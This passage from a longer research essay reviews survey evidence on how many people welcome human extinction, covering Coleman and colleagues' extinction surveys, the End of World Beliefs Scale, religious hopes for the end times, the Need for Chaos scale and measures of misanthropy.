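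The main article names the leading reasons for thinking extinction bad, but not those for thinking it good. Average ratings of the latter would reveal little about the people who welcome extinction anyway, because all participants rated the list and only 12 of the 185 had answered "good". Someone who dreads extinction can still recognize that relief for other species is the strongest argument for it.

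The arguments of people who publicly advocate extinction are better known than those of survey participants. Moynihan (2020), in *Solve suffering by blowing up the universe?*, describes the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose founder believes that our extinction would end the damage we do to each other and to ecosystems. He also discusses Benatar, who recommends that we stop having children and gradually die out. Some survey participants may have similar ideas, but we shouldn't assume so. These advocates have worked out a position to defend in public, while a participant who ticks "good" may have spent only a few seconds on the question and might be thinking of damage to the rainforest, a painful divorce or that day's news.

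In the 2024 survey, about half the participants assumed that extinction would be sudden and half that it would be gradual. They considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they thought extinction was bad whether or not it involved suffering. This suggests that ordinary people object to the end of humanity itself, or at least to everyone's death, as well as to the pain. The 2019 rankings had left that question partly open.

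Most participants pictured a painful catastrophe. Someone who pictured that and still answered "good" expressed a much harsher attitude than someone who pictured a quiet decline in births. The main article reports what participants pictured only for the sample as a whole, so the 17 people who answered "good" could have pictured either. Coleman and colleagues told some participants about possible causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and acknowledge that asking about one specific cause might produce different answers from asking about extinction in general. Answers about a specific cause would be more useful for estimating the pool, since someone who would welcome a gentle disappearance might be horrified by a plague.

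### Why a low priority is not approval

Coleman and colleagues also asked how much effort society should put into preventing extinction. In the 2022 survey, 62.7% of participants agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median participant thought society spends 2% of global income on prevention and should spend 11%.

Participants in 2024 were less enthusiastic when they had to compare extinction with other problems. They ranked eight issues from most important (1) to least important (8), with these average results:

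| Issue | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.32 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 |
| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 |

People rank an issue low for many reasons, including that they think it unlikely to get worse, that they believe others are dealing with it, or that a different problem is hurting someone they know. Car crashes came last, for example, though hardly anyone approves of them. So the sixth place doesn't show that people are indifferent to extinction.

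Participants also disagreed strongly about where to rank extinction. The standard deviation of its ranks was 2.73, the largest for any of the eight issues and more than the 2.29 that an even spread across all eight places would give. Many participants must therefore have ranked it near the top and many others near the bottom. Some of those who ranked it last may be untroubled by the prospect, but their ranking does not distinguish them from people who consider extinction terrible and very unlikely.

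An important reason participants don't give preventing extinction the highest priority seems to be that they think extinction is unlikely. The 2022 participants stated how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve the very highest priority. Their median answer was 30%, while their median estimate of the actual probability was 5%. For 71.4% of them, the required probability was higher than their own estimate. In China, the median required probability was 40%, and 64.3% of participants required a probability higher than their own estimate.

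Few participants seem to have given up on prevention. In the 2022 survey, 92.4% said that humanity could take actions that would at least slightly reduce the risk. In 2024, participants rated governments as having the most power to reduce it (an average of 5.78 out of 7) and typical individual citizens as having the least (3.04). Coleman and colleagues point out that a person might still expect such efforts to achieve very little, or believe that extinction is inevitable in the long run. Such fatalism would make prevention a lower priority without making extinction more welcome.

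People's stated priorities were also often inconsistent with their other answers. Of the 185 Americans in the 2022 survey, 116 agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority, and 132 gave probabilities implying that extinction is not yet likely enough to justify that priority. At least 63 people, a third of the sample, must have done both. Many people agree readily with a worthy-sounding statement, and few are used to thinking in terms of probability thresholds.

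Two experiments in 2023 tested whether changing people's reasoning would change their priorities. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, one group considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. They first said how likely that risk would have to be to deserve the highest priority, then answered the same question about human extinction. The comparison made the stakes of extinction more obvious, and their median answer for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group. Yet both groups gave extinction prevention about the same priority relative to healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness. On a scale from −3 (strongly favoring the other issue) to +3 (strongly favoring extinction prevention), the averages were 0.64 and 0.54.

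The second experiment, with 568 Americans, included a 10-to-15-minute training course in expected value reasoning, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Participants practiced on examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands of people. The training lowered their median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5% but had no effect on their priorities, which averaged −0.69 with the training and −0.68 without it.

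Coleman and colleagues concluded that these priorities appear relatively fixed and hard to change by reasoning, but the two control groups give some grounds for doubt. They came from the same panel two months apart and used the same scale, yet one leaned toward extinction prevention (0.54) and the other away from it (−0.68), a gap far larger than the effect of either experimental treatment. One possible reason is that participants in the first experiment had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone in the world if it came about, while those in the second had answered more abstract questions. Their priorities may have been easier to shift with a vivid description than by argument. A low priority on such a scale may mean only that the participant was not picturing everyone's death at the time.

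## Beliefs about the end of the world: who thinks it will be good?

Some people look forward to the end of the world. Many Christians hope for the return of Jesus, and many Muslims hope for the coming of the Mahdi, a redeemer expected in the last days. If these hopes counted as welcoming human extinction, far more people might welcome it than the one in fifteen Americans who told Coleman and colleagues that it would be good.

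The most detailed evidence on these hopes comes from Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. They found that evangelical Protestants and Muslims viewed the end most positively, and that people with no religion had very little enthusiasm for it.

### The End of World Beliefs Scale

Earlier research had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. Billet and his colleagues suspected that people who agree about the timing can disagree about nearly everything else. They developed a new questionnaire, the End of World Beliefs Scale, in six pilot studies with 2,079 students and members of the public in Canada and the United States. It has 25 items, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), and measures five dimensions:

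- **Perceived closeness:** how soon the end will come.
- **Anthropogenic causality:** whether humans will cause it.
- **Theogenic causality:** whether God or another supernatural force will cause it.
- **Personal control:** how much influence a person feels they have over the outcome.
- **Emotional valence:** whether the end will ultimately be good or bad.

The last of these includes the word "ultimately", so a person who expects years of war and plague followed by a restored Earth can think the end will be good and still dread those years. Billet told DW that, at the other extreme, some people believe nothing good will come afterwards, for example because a nuclear war will kill everyone.

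The main study followed in mid-2025, with 1,409 American adults whose average age was 50. They were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. After completing the scale, each participant read about one randomly chosen type of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. About 280 people read about each type.

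Participants then rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it. Felton's *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (2026) quotes the three actions from the paper: devoting 10% of US GDP to the risk, instituting martial law, and "completely overthrowing the current government and social order".

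### How many expect the end in their lifetime

In the main study, 28.9% of participants (about 407 people) agreed that the world will end within their lifetime, but this figure doesn't measure how many thought that would be good.

The 95% interval would be roughly 26.5% to 31.3% if the sample were random, but the researchers recruited for religious variety, so the overall percentage may partly reflect the mix of religions. Jews and Muslims are such small groups in the United States that Pew Research Center's survey on the end times had too few of them to report on separately. A study that compares them with larger groups needs more of them than a random sample would supply.

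StudyFinds points out that the figure is close to the 29% to 39% of Americans who say in national polls that they are living in the end times, but those polls measure a different belief. In Pew's survey, 63% of evangelicals said we are living in the end times, but 50% were not sure whether Jesus would return in their lifetime and another 21% thought he would not. That leaves at most 29% who expected to see him return, so at least a third of evangelicals must think of the end times as a period that could outlast them.

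Polls about redeemers give higher figures. Torres (2017) cites a 2010 Pew poll in which 41% of Americans said that Jesus would probably or definitely return by 2050. In a 2012 poll of Muslims, 83% in Afghanistan, 72% in Iraq and 68% in Turkey expected the Mahdi to come within their lifetime. Most of these people presumably also hope the redeemer will come, but the event they expect is not human extinction.

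Among Americans in general, people who think the world will end in their lifetime see global risks as more severe than others do, fear them more and want costly action to stop them, Billet told DW. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* reports that end-of-world beliefs generally declined with age, except among evangelicals and Muslims. Billet also mentions young people's dread of a climate apocalypse. A 25-year-old who despairs about the climate and a retired evangelical who awaits the Second Coming could both agree that the world will end in their lifetime.

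### Who thinks the end will be good

*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards* (Petrova, 2026) reports that evangelicals and Muslims tended to see the end of the world as a necessary step toward a better state. Of the Christian groups, evangelicals felt the most positive about the end. Evangelicals and Muslims also scored high on the belief that a divine force will cause it. Nonreligious participants scored very low on both dimensions.

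These comparisons use average scores, so they do not show how many people in each group think the end will be good. Evangelicals could score higher than Catholics even if only a minority of evangelicals held that view. A high average could come from mild optimism among most members of a group or strong enthusiasm among some.

The low scores of nonreligious participants are the most useful result for estimating how many people welcome extinction, because someone who expects neither divine intervention nor an afterlife is more likely to picture the end of the world as everyone's death or the collapse of civilization. If a large share of Americans welcomed extinction itself, positive views of the end should be fairly common in this group, and apparently they are not.

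A small minority could still welcome extinction. If one nonreligious participant in fifteen gave the end of the world the top score on a scale from 1 to 7, and the others averaged 1.5, the group's average would be less than 1.9, which is still very low. The result is therefore compatible with one person in fifteen welcoming extinction, but not with a share several times as large.

### Why a hopeful believer may not welcome extinction

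Christianity and Islam traditionally teach that God will raise the dead and judge them, so in both religions people continue to exist after the world as we know it ends. A believer can hope for that end and still reject human extinction.

"Apocalypse" originally meant a revelation, not destruction. Matthew Gabriele, a historian of medieval religion, explains in Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us* that the Greek *apokálypsis* refers to the unveiling of a truth. Some believers still understand it in a similar way. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a cross-national study of religion and the perception of climate risks, cites earlier research in which mostly young evangelical undergraduates saw the apocalypse as a possible renewal rather than outright destruction.

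Many prophecies include terrible suffering, and Billet said that some people expect the restored Earth to be "especially for the righteous". A believer might accept the deaths of most people for the sake of what follows. This is closer to approving of a near-extinction catastrophe than of extinction, because the believer expects some people to enjoy the restored world.

In the 2019 experiments, people who read that survivors would eventually reach a utopia were much more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, since humanity then had more to lose. Religious hope could have the same effect, because someone who looks forward to people living on a restored Earth has a particular reason to object to human extinction.

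### Is the end God's to bring?

A believer may also think that only God should bring about the end of the world and that humans should not hasten it. The main study allows a partial test of this idea. If people leave the end to God, those who believe God will cause it should be less inclined to intervene in global risks.

Participants who thought a divine force would cause the end of the world were less willing to support extreme action against the risk they had read about. The researchers controlled for political conservatism and neuroticism, and checked whether religious fundamentalism or conspiratorial thinking could explain the results. The dimensions of end-of-world belief still predicted people's responses.

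Someone who would not try to prevent a disaster might still refuse to help cause one. A believer might oppose extreme measures to prevent it because interfering with God's plan seems presumptuous, because nothing humans do could change that plan, or because they would welcome the disaster. Only the first reason would also clearly keep someone from helping to bring about the end.

People who think the end of the world will be good were more likely than others to support extreme action to prevent a catastrophe. If they wanted a catastrophe, they should have opposed such action. They were also more tolerant of the risks, which fits somewhat better with welcoming a catastrophe. The researchers called the support for extreme action puzzling, and Gabriele also found it counterintuitive.

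Billet told DW that people who believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. These beliefs may explain the tolerance, though they explain these people's calm better than they explain their willingness to accept martial law.

Gabriele's account of religious traditions suggests why some Catholic and Orthodox believers could consider the end of the world good and still work against a disaster that came too early. He thinks people in these traditions might hope to delay the end by supporting a divinely anointed king or making society more just. Calvinists, who believe in predestination, would see little point in trying to influence sacred history. But Billet and colleagues found that evangelicals and Muslims had the most positive views of the end, so Catholic and Orthodox ideas can't be the whole explanation.

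The choice of extreme actions may matter more. A person who wants the present order to end might support overthrowing the government whether or not it would reduce the risk of a pandemic. Some of the apparent support for prevention would then be a desire for upheaval. The checks for fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking don't rule this out, because a person can want upheaval without having either trait.

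Some participants may also have tended to agree with any statement, which would make positive valence, risk tolerance and support for extreme action rise together. This can't explain all the results, because the same tendency should have made believers in divine causation more supportive of extreme action, and they were less supportive.

These relationships are too weak to predict what a particular believer would do. According to StudyFinds, end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. The study was also observational, so the beliefs may not have caused the differences.

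Some people who believe in a divine plan still see a part for themselves in it. Billet says in UBC Psychology's news release that both religious and nonreligious participants thought humans play an important role in the fate of the species. Gabriele mentions Christian nationalists who think the conquest of Iran will lead to Armageddon.

*Why is JD Vance Talking about the End Times?* (Neiheisel and Djupe, 2026) discusses a recent interview in which the US vice president said that he "wouldn't be shocked" if we were living in the end time, and that he had accepted that his actions as a leader may hasten it. Accepting this possibility doesn't mean trying to bring it about, and a Christian who speaks of the end time is unlikely to mean extinction. But the remark shows that a believer can see the end as part of God's plan and still think that human decisions affect when it comes.

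An early version of the abstract by Billet and colleagues mentions the hypothesis that end-of-world beliefs can lead to anything "from passive comfort to revolutionary violence". In their main study, they asked about preventing global risks, not about helping to bring about the end, so we can't tell from it how many believers are near the violent extreme. Hope for a divinely ordained end is weak evidence at best that someone would help a hostile AI kill everyone, because a person who longs for resurrection and judgment has no obvious reason to do so.

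### Belief in an immortal soul and forecasts of human extinction

Religious belief may also change how people react to a forecast that humanity will end. Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2016), in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, reported five studies of people's responses to an article predicting this. Participants who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted the prediction less than those who did not.

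In the study described in *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios* (Levesque, 2016), participants answered questions about their religion weeks in advance so that they would not guess the purpose of the research. They later read about the end of the world in what they thought was a study of personality and the evaluation of scientific articles.

In the first study, people who believed in a soul were less resistant to the article about the end of the world. Believers may simply have been more willing to agree with anything that sounded scientific, so in the second study 81 participants also read an unrelated scientific article. Believers and nonbelievers accepted the unrelated article about equally, but believers again agreed more with the one about the end of the world.

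The other three studies concerned "symbolic immortality", the idea that a person lives on through fame, works of art or the memories of others. In the third study, some of the 80 participants first filled in a questionnaire that made them think about this kind of immortality. Among strong believers in a soul, those who had filled it in agreed less with the end-of-the-world article than those who had not.

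The fourth study, with 144 participants, tested whether any unpleasant or death-related thought would have the same effect. One group thought about symbolic immortality, another about their own death and a third about severe dental pain. Strong believers in a soul agreed with the article significantly less after thinking about symbolic immortality than after either of the other topics.

The fifth study, with 74 participants, moved the predicted end to between 50 and 200 years in the future, and both effects remained. Lifshin said the change was meant to ensure that participants' friends and relatives, and even their future children and grandchildren, would not die in the event. However, 50 years is too short for that, because a participant aged 20 would be 70 by then and could easily have living children and grandchildren.

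In these studies, "accepting" an end-of-the-world scenario means agreeing with a prediction, not approving of the outcome. The studies therefore measure whether people expect extinction and don't show how many would welcome it. The researchers' explanation is that the prospect is less threatening to people who think they will survive it as souls. Those people could still think extinction would be terrible.

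The evidence for this explanation is also limited. Researchers can't randomly assign people to believe in a soul, and believers differ from nonbelievers in many other ways. In particular, believers may already have learned from their religion that the world will end, which would make such a forecast more plausible to them. The unrelated article in the second study doesn't rule this out.

The effect of thinking about symbolic immortality is harder to explain in this way, because it appeared when the researchers compared believers with other believers. But the groups were small. The third study had 80 participants, which would mean 20 per group if they were divided evenly by belief and by questionnaire. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. Small studies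 that do find an effect also tend to overestimate its size.

If the effect is real, it suggests that believers resist the idea of extinction more when they think about what they will leave behind. A reputation or a work of art needs people to remember it, even if a soul can survive without humanity. This would fit the high rating that participants in the 2022 American survey gave to the loss of human progress.

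## The Need for Chaos scale: how many people wish for destruction?

The Need for Chaos scale measures the urge to see things destroyed. A person can think the end of the world would be good without feeling this urge. Published estimates of how many Americans feel it range from about 5% to 40%, mainly because they use different cutoffs. The scale also combines statements about burning institutions with one about a near-extinction catastrophe, and many more people may agree with the statements about institutions.

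### A scale for explaining rumors

*The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023, *American Political Science Review*) examines why people spread damaging and poorly supported stories about politicians. It covers eight surveys with 10,921 Americans between 2018 and 2022. The usual explanation is partisanship, but some people share such stories about both parties, including their own. The researchers suspected that these people wanted to bring down the whole political system. They called this mindset the Need for Chaos, which they defined to include the hope that something new will follow the destruction.

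Their theory is that people who like to dominate others often support the existing hierarchy, but may hope to gain status by upsetting it if they feel that society has pushed them to its margins. In this theory, the Need for Chaos is a state of mind that circumstances can strengthen or weaken, rather than a fixed personality trait.

To build the scale, the researchers gave 11 statements to 1,004 American adults and kept the seven that best measured a single attitude. Participants rate each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). If the average of the seven ratings is *m*, the score is (*m* − 1)/6, so it runs from 0 to 1. The mean score in this first sample was 0.17, which corresponds to an average rating of about 2.

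In five of the surveys, participants read rumors then circulating online, such as a story that Barack Obama had created a "shadow-government" to take down Donald Trump. Participants who were one standard deviation higher in the Need for Chaos scored about 10 percentage points higher on willingness to share the rumors and about 7 points higher on belief in them. This was true of rumors about either party. When asked for their reasons, high scorers tended to say that a rumor would mobilize others against groups they disliked or amuse their friends. They were less likely than others to say they chose it because it came closest to the truth.

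Other researchers have found similar connections. *Who knowingly shares false political information online?* reports that 14% of participants in a 2022 American survey admitted to doing so, and that this group had a higher Need for Chaos. PsyPost's *The need for chaos is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories* (2023) describes a study in which neither partisanship nor ideology reliably predicted who would share conspiracy theories. The researchers thought earlier accounts of both partisanship and chaos needed more nuance.

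### Four groups in four countries

The main source on prevalence is *Some people just want to watch the world burn* (Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, 2021), published in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*. Its 12,250 participants answered the seven statements in December 2018 and January 2019. YouGov surveyed 5,000 people in the United States and 5,105 in the United Kingdom, and the online survey company now called Dynata surveyed just over 1,000 each in Canada and Australia. The researchers weighted the samples to match each country's population.

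Any cutoff between people who want chaos and people who don't would be arbitrary, so Arceneaux and colleagues used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. Four groups fitted the data well. The table shows each group's average answers on a scale from 1 to 7, with the statements shortened.

| Statement | Low Chaos | Rebuilders | Medium Chaos | High Chaos |
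|---|---|---|---|---|
| I enjoy it when natural disasters hit foreign countries | 1.15 | 2.06 | 3.54 | 6.05 |
| I fantasize about a disaster that kills most of humanity so that a few can start again | 1.30 | 3.48 | 3.70 | 6.09 |
| Society should be burned to the ground | 1.20 | 3.90 | 3.69 | 6.11 |
| Our political and social institutions make me think "let them all burn" | 1.80 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 5.90 |
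| We need to tear down our social institutions and start over | 2.26 | 4.34 | 3.92 | 5.69 |
| I need chaos around me because life is boring without it | 1.43 | 2.49 | 3.69 | 5.99 |
| Sometimes I feel like destroying beautiful things | 1.07 | 1.29 | 4.14 | 6.57 |

The sizes of the groups varied by country:

| Country | Low Chaos | Rebuilders | Medium Chaos | High Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69% | 10% | 17% | 5% |
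| United Kingdom | 70% | 13% | 15% | 3% |
| Canada | 66% | 8% | 16% | 10% |
| Australia | 60% | 11% | 21% | 8% |

The High Chaos group agreed with every statement, most strongly with the one about destroying beautiful things. The group was at least as large in Canada and Australia as in the United States, and probably larger, which is surprising if American polarization drives the wish for chaos. But both samples from the survey company YouGov had small High Chaos groups, and both from its competitor Dynata had larger ones, so the figures don't show whether the difference is between the countries or between the companies' panels.

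The researchers mostly set the Medium Chaos group aside. Its members tended to choose the middle of other scales too, and those in the United States and the United Kingdom were more likely to admit that they don't take surveys seriously.

### Where the figures between 5% and 40% come from

Neither journal article's main text gives the percentage who agreed with each statement. The best-known percentages come from press reports on an early version of the rumor study, titled *A need for chaos and the sharing of hostile political rumors*. According to Raw Story's *Trump's hardcore fans crave 'chaos'* (2019), 24% of more than 6,000 participants said that society should be burned to the ground. *Forces of Chaos*, a post on the website MetaFilter, reported that 40% agreed with the statement about tearing down institutions. The early version's abstract says that chaotic motivations have "some hold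 in up to 40 percent" of Americans.

These percentages probably overstate agreement. In *Why do some people want to watch the world burn?*, Elwood (2021) introduces an interview with Arceneaux by saying that around 40% "either agreed with or did not disagree with" such statements, which would include everyone who chose the midpoint.

The 24% may include midpoint answers too. The group averages and sizes in the 2021 article imply that Americans' answers to the statement about burning society averaged about 2.1. If 24% of that sample had chosen 5 or higher, the other 76% would have had to average about 1.2 or less, so nearly all of them would have strongly disagreed. But the sample included a sizable Medium Chaos group, whose answers tended to be near the midpoint. This is only a rough check, because the 24% came from other surveys.

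Later estimates are lower, but they also depend on the definition. Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* reports that about 15% of Americans gravitate toward chaos, combining the Rebuilders and the High Chaos group. Outside the Beltway's *Burn it All Down* quotes Petersen saying that nearly a third of participants showed a need for chaos. The article also reports that for about 5% of voters, a desire to see the entire political elite destroyed had replaced party loyalty.

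Two American surveys from almost the same week in early 2025 got quite different results. For Young and Arceneaux's *A need for chaos powers some Americans’ support for Elon Musk*, YouGov asked 1,600 people about four of the statements, including those about killing most of humanity, burning society and tearing down institutions. Fewer than 20% agreed with each one. Verasight's *More reject than embrace the urge to let U.S. institutions 'all burn'* reports that 29% of 1,000 people agreed with the statement about letting institutions burn, 28% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 43% disagreed.

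The difference in wording is unlikely to explain the gap. In the 2018 data, more people agreed with the statement about tearing institutions down than with the one about letting them burn, yet fewer than 20% agreed with the tearing-down statement in YouGov's 2025 survey. The gap more likely comes from differences in the panels or the answer options. A journalist could also turn Verasight's 29% into 57% by counting everyone who did not disagree.

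### The statement about killing most of humanity

The published averages give only a wide range for how many people agreed (chose 5 or higher) with the statement about a disaster that kills most of humanity. The High Chaos group averaged 6.09, so at least about 70% of them must have agreed, which would be at least 3% of the American sample. The mean answer of all the Americans was about 2.2. Anyone who agreed was at least 4 points above the minimum of 1, so no more than about 29% can have done so. The 2025 survey by Young and Arceneaux lowers the upper limit to 20%.

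In a German version of the scale, the maximum share who could have agreed is lower still. Bertrams and Krispenz tested it on 817 German-speaking adults recruited through Prolific, who were not representative of their countries. The mean answer to the statement about humanity was 1.60, with a standard deviation of 1.23. For an answer *x*, the product (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) is zero if *x* is 1 or 2, and at least 12 if *x* is 5 or more. The mean and standard deviation imply that this product averaged about 1.27, so at most 1.27/12, or about 11%, of the participants can have agreed (answered 5 or more). The true share was probably well below that, because reaching 11% would require nobody to have chosen 3 or 4.

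The German wording may have deterred some people from agreeing. It translates as "I like to picture" such a disaster, while the English original is "I fantasize about" it. An English speaker who broods about the collapse of civilization, or reads a lot of post-apocalyptic novels, could agree with the original without liking the idea.

### Who scores high

In all four countries that Arceneaux and colleagues studied, men and younger people were more likely to be Rebuilders or in the High Chaos group. People with less education were more often Rebuilders. Young and Arceneaux also found the highest scores in 2025 among people under 40, those with less education and those who paid the least attention to politics.

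The High Chaos group leaned to the right, though not exclusively. The researchers modeled the chance of belonging to it for a male baby boomer with no degree and an average personality. In the United States, the chance was 6% if he was very right-wing and 1% to 3% otherwise. In Canada, it was 12% if he was very right-wing, but also 10% if he was moderately left-wing. In 2025, Americans with high scores trusted Elon Musk, his Department of Government Efficiency and Trump more than other Americans did, and trusted the federal government, journalists and "people in general" less.

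One of the surveys by Petersen and colleagues tested the theory about thwarted status. It measured how willing participants were to take risks for status, how lonely they felt, and where they placed themselves on a ladder from the worst-off people in society to the best-off. Lonely people, status-seekers and people who put themselves on the lower rungs had a higher Need for Chaos. The link between status-seeking and Need for Chaos disappeared among people who were not lonely at all and among those near the top of the ladder.

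Another survey asked 1,006 white and 1,157 Black Americans whether they felt their own place in society, or their group's, was under threat. Need for Chaos scores were most strongly linked to the fear of losing one's own position. Average scores were 0.22 for white women, 0.25 for white men, 0.28 for Black women and 0.30 for Black men. These differences are small, and all four averages correspond to disagreement with the statements. Black participants reported more threats to their status, while white men's scores rose more steeply with most kinds of perceived threat.

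The German study supports this theory only weakly. The correlation between the seven-statement scale and participants' own view of their social position was −0.10, which was not statistically significant by the researchers' standard. Self-control was a better predictor (−0.27), with less self-controlled people scoring higher on the scale.

### How many of the answers are sincere?

Agreeing with any statement on the original scale raises a person's score, so someone who agrees with everything gets the highest possible score. Petersen and colleagues therefore added two statements in favor of order, for which agreement lowers the score. Scores on the revised scale had a very similar distribution to the original scores, which the researchers found reassuring.

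This reply has two weaknesses. First, two statements can only slightly offset the other seven, so a person who answers 7 to all nine still scores 0.78 out of 1, which is very high. Second, the new statements may measure something else. Someone may dislike the strict tone of "We need to uphold order by doing what is right, not what is wrong" without wanting to destroy anything. In the German data, the two statements were only weakly related to the other seven, and Bertrams and Krispenz provisionally recommend the shorter scale.

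Some of the High Chaos group's other answers also look like a habit of agreeing. Arceneaux and colleagues asked the American and British participants about six statements that point in different political directions. In both countries the High Chaos group agreed more with every statement than the Low Chaos group did, after adjustment for age, education, personality and ideology. For instance, the Americans in the group were more inclined to say both that all further immigration should stop and that the death penalty is never justified. About half of the twelve differences across the two countries were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers found no consistent political outlook in the group beyond a dislike of immigration, and described its members as nihilists.

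However, a habit of agreeing can't explain everything. The British members of the group rated their likelihood of voting about 2 points lower than Low Chaos participants did, on a scale from 0 to 10.

Joke answers are a related problem. In one of their surveys, Petersen and colleagues kept only participants who said they "never" give humorous or insincere answers. They also removed people who gave the same rating to Bernie Sanders, Ted Cruz, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The Need for Chaos still predicted willingness to share rumors, but the effect was only 4 percentage points, the smallest in any of their surveys. The largest was 19 points. The surveys differed in other ways, so the screening may not be the reason, but we would expect a smaller effect here if insincere participants had inflated it in the other surveys.

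Random clicking is a less plausible explanation for most of the answers. Bertrams and Krispenz gave the scale again to 681 of their participants, about three weeks later on average, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.76. People who click at random would not produce such stable scores. But people who habitually agree with statements, or who give the same joke answers each time, could.

The German study gives another reason to doubt the size of the High Chaos group. Nobody in it averaged more than 5.29 across the seven statements, whereas the High Chaos group in the 2021 article averaged about 6.1. If such a group had made up 3% of the German-speaking participants, as it did in the United Kingdom, it would have had about 25 members. Extreme destructiveness may be rarer in German-speaking countries, or among these participants, who leaned slightly left. The stricter wording of some statements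 may also have lowered their scores. Or many members of the earlier group may have been careless respondents, whom Prolific and the researchers' checks kept out of the German study. Careless answers could make up much of a group as small as 3% to 5%.

### Burning institutions, killing people and ending the species

Even sincere agreement with the scale does not always express a wish for death. The Rebuilders are the best example. They averaged slightly above the midpoint on letting institutions burn and tearing them down, but below it on the disaster that kills most of humanity (3.48) and far below it on destroying beautiful things (1.29). Arceneaux and colleagues think many of them imagine remaking society without violence.

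In the rumor study, Petersen and colleagues take a harsher view, writing that people with a high Need for Chaos "are not idealists" and want respect for themselves, not a better society for everyone. Both descriptions could be right about different people, since the overall score combines would-be reformers with people who enjoy destruction. Bertrams and Krispenz found that the German answers fitted two separate attitudes, enjoyment of destruction and chaos as a way to rebuild, better than a single one. But the two attitudes had a correlation of 0.64, so many people who want to start over must also take some pleasure in the destruction. The researchers had not planned this analysis and regard it as preliminary.

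No statement on the scale describes human extinction. The closest one describes a disaster that kills most of humanity but leaves survivors, so it could miss some people who disagree with it because they want nobody to survive.

The status theory suggests that most people who want chaos would not want extinction. If they hope to rise in the new order, they need other people to be left to look up to them. But the theory does not cover everyone. Petersen and colleagues mention school shooters, whose rage at rejection can end in their own deaths as well. Such people seem to want revenge more than a higher position, and they could get it even if nobody survived.

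The High Chaos group contains 5% of Americans, and 6.7% of respondents told Coleman and colleagues that extinction would be good, but these similar percentages are not evidence that the two groups are the same people. Someone may think the world would be better off without humans and still be gentle and law-abiding. People who enjoy foreign disasters may not want their own family to die in one.

The scale is more informative about violence than about extinction. In the German study, it correlated at 0.48 with the belief that political violence can be justified and at 0.35 with willingness to break the law or use violence for one's group. In the 2021 article, Americans in the High Chaos group rated their likelihood of joining an illegal protest 2.8 points higher than Low Chaos participants did, on a scale from 0 to 10. The difference in the United Kingdom was only 0.9 points. These are stated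 intentions, and even a sincere intention to join an illegal protest is far from a willingness to help kill everyone.

Need for Chaos scores correlated more weakly (0.29) with misanthropy, which Bertrams and Krispenz measured with statements about hatred and embitterment toward other people. Misanthropy therefore statistically accounts for only about 8% of the variation in Need for Chaos scores. Bertrams and Krispenz note that the Need for Chaos scale is not primarily about hatred of human beings, although someone who agrees with its statements accepts enormous harm to people.

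## Surveys of misanthropy and of the view that having children is wrong

Bertrams and Krispenz measured misanthropy as hatred and embitterment toward other people. Other writers use the word for distrust of people, or for the belief that the world would be better without humans. Distrust is by far the most common of these attitudes and the weakest evidence of how anyone feels about human extinction.

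### What people mean by misanthropy

Hazlitt's *Why People Hate* describes a comparison of thirty countries and regions by Natalia Melgar, Máximo Rossi and Tom Smith, who define misanthropy as "hatred, dislike, or distrust of humankind". A person can have one of these attitudes without the others. For example, someone who counts their change in every shop distrusts shopkeepers but may not dislike them.

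People can believe that the world would be better without humans and feel no ill will toward them, because the belief is a judgment about consequences. Taylor, in *Taylor on Good Riddance*, writes that human extinction would benefit "the Earth's Community of Life", because habitat destruction would stop and forests, lakes and oceans would slowly recover.

A person can want far fewer humans without wanting extinction. Do the Math's *8 billion will die* (2025) says the planet would be better off with far fewer humans. The writer notes that people may call him a misanthrope for this, though he has never said he dislikes people. He counts humans among those who would benefit, so he presumably wants some to remain.

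Surveys of the general public have mostly measured distrust. Bertrams and Krispenz used statements about hatred, which come closer to measuring contempt, but their sample was unrepresentative, so their results can't show how common contempt is.

### Distrust of other people

Smith (1996), in *Factors Relating to Misanthropy in Contemporary American Society*, drew on the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults that began in 1972. His index of misanthropy combines three of its questions, whose wording Downey, in *Trust and Well-Being*, gives in full:

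- **Trust:** whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful in dealing with people".
- **Fairness:** whether most people would take advantage of you if they got a chance, or would try to be fair.
- **Helpfulness:** whether people mostly try to be helpful or are "mostly just looking out for themselves".

The more unfavorable answers a person gives, the more misanthropic they are on this index.

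On that definition, the United States has many misanthropes. Well-Being in America's data essay on the survey, *The Long Retreat of Trust*, reports that 24.8% of Americans said in 2024 that most people can be trusted, down from 46.6% in 1972.

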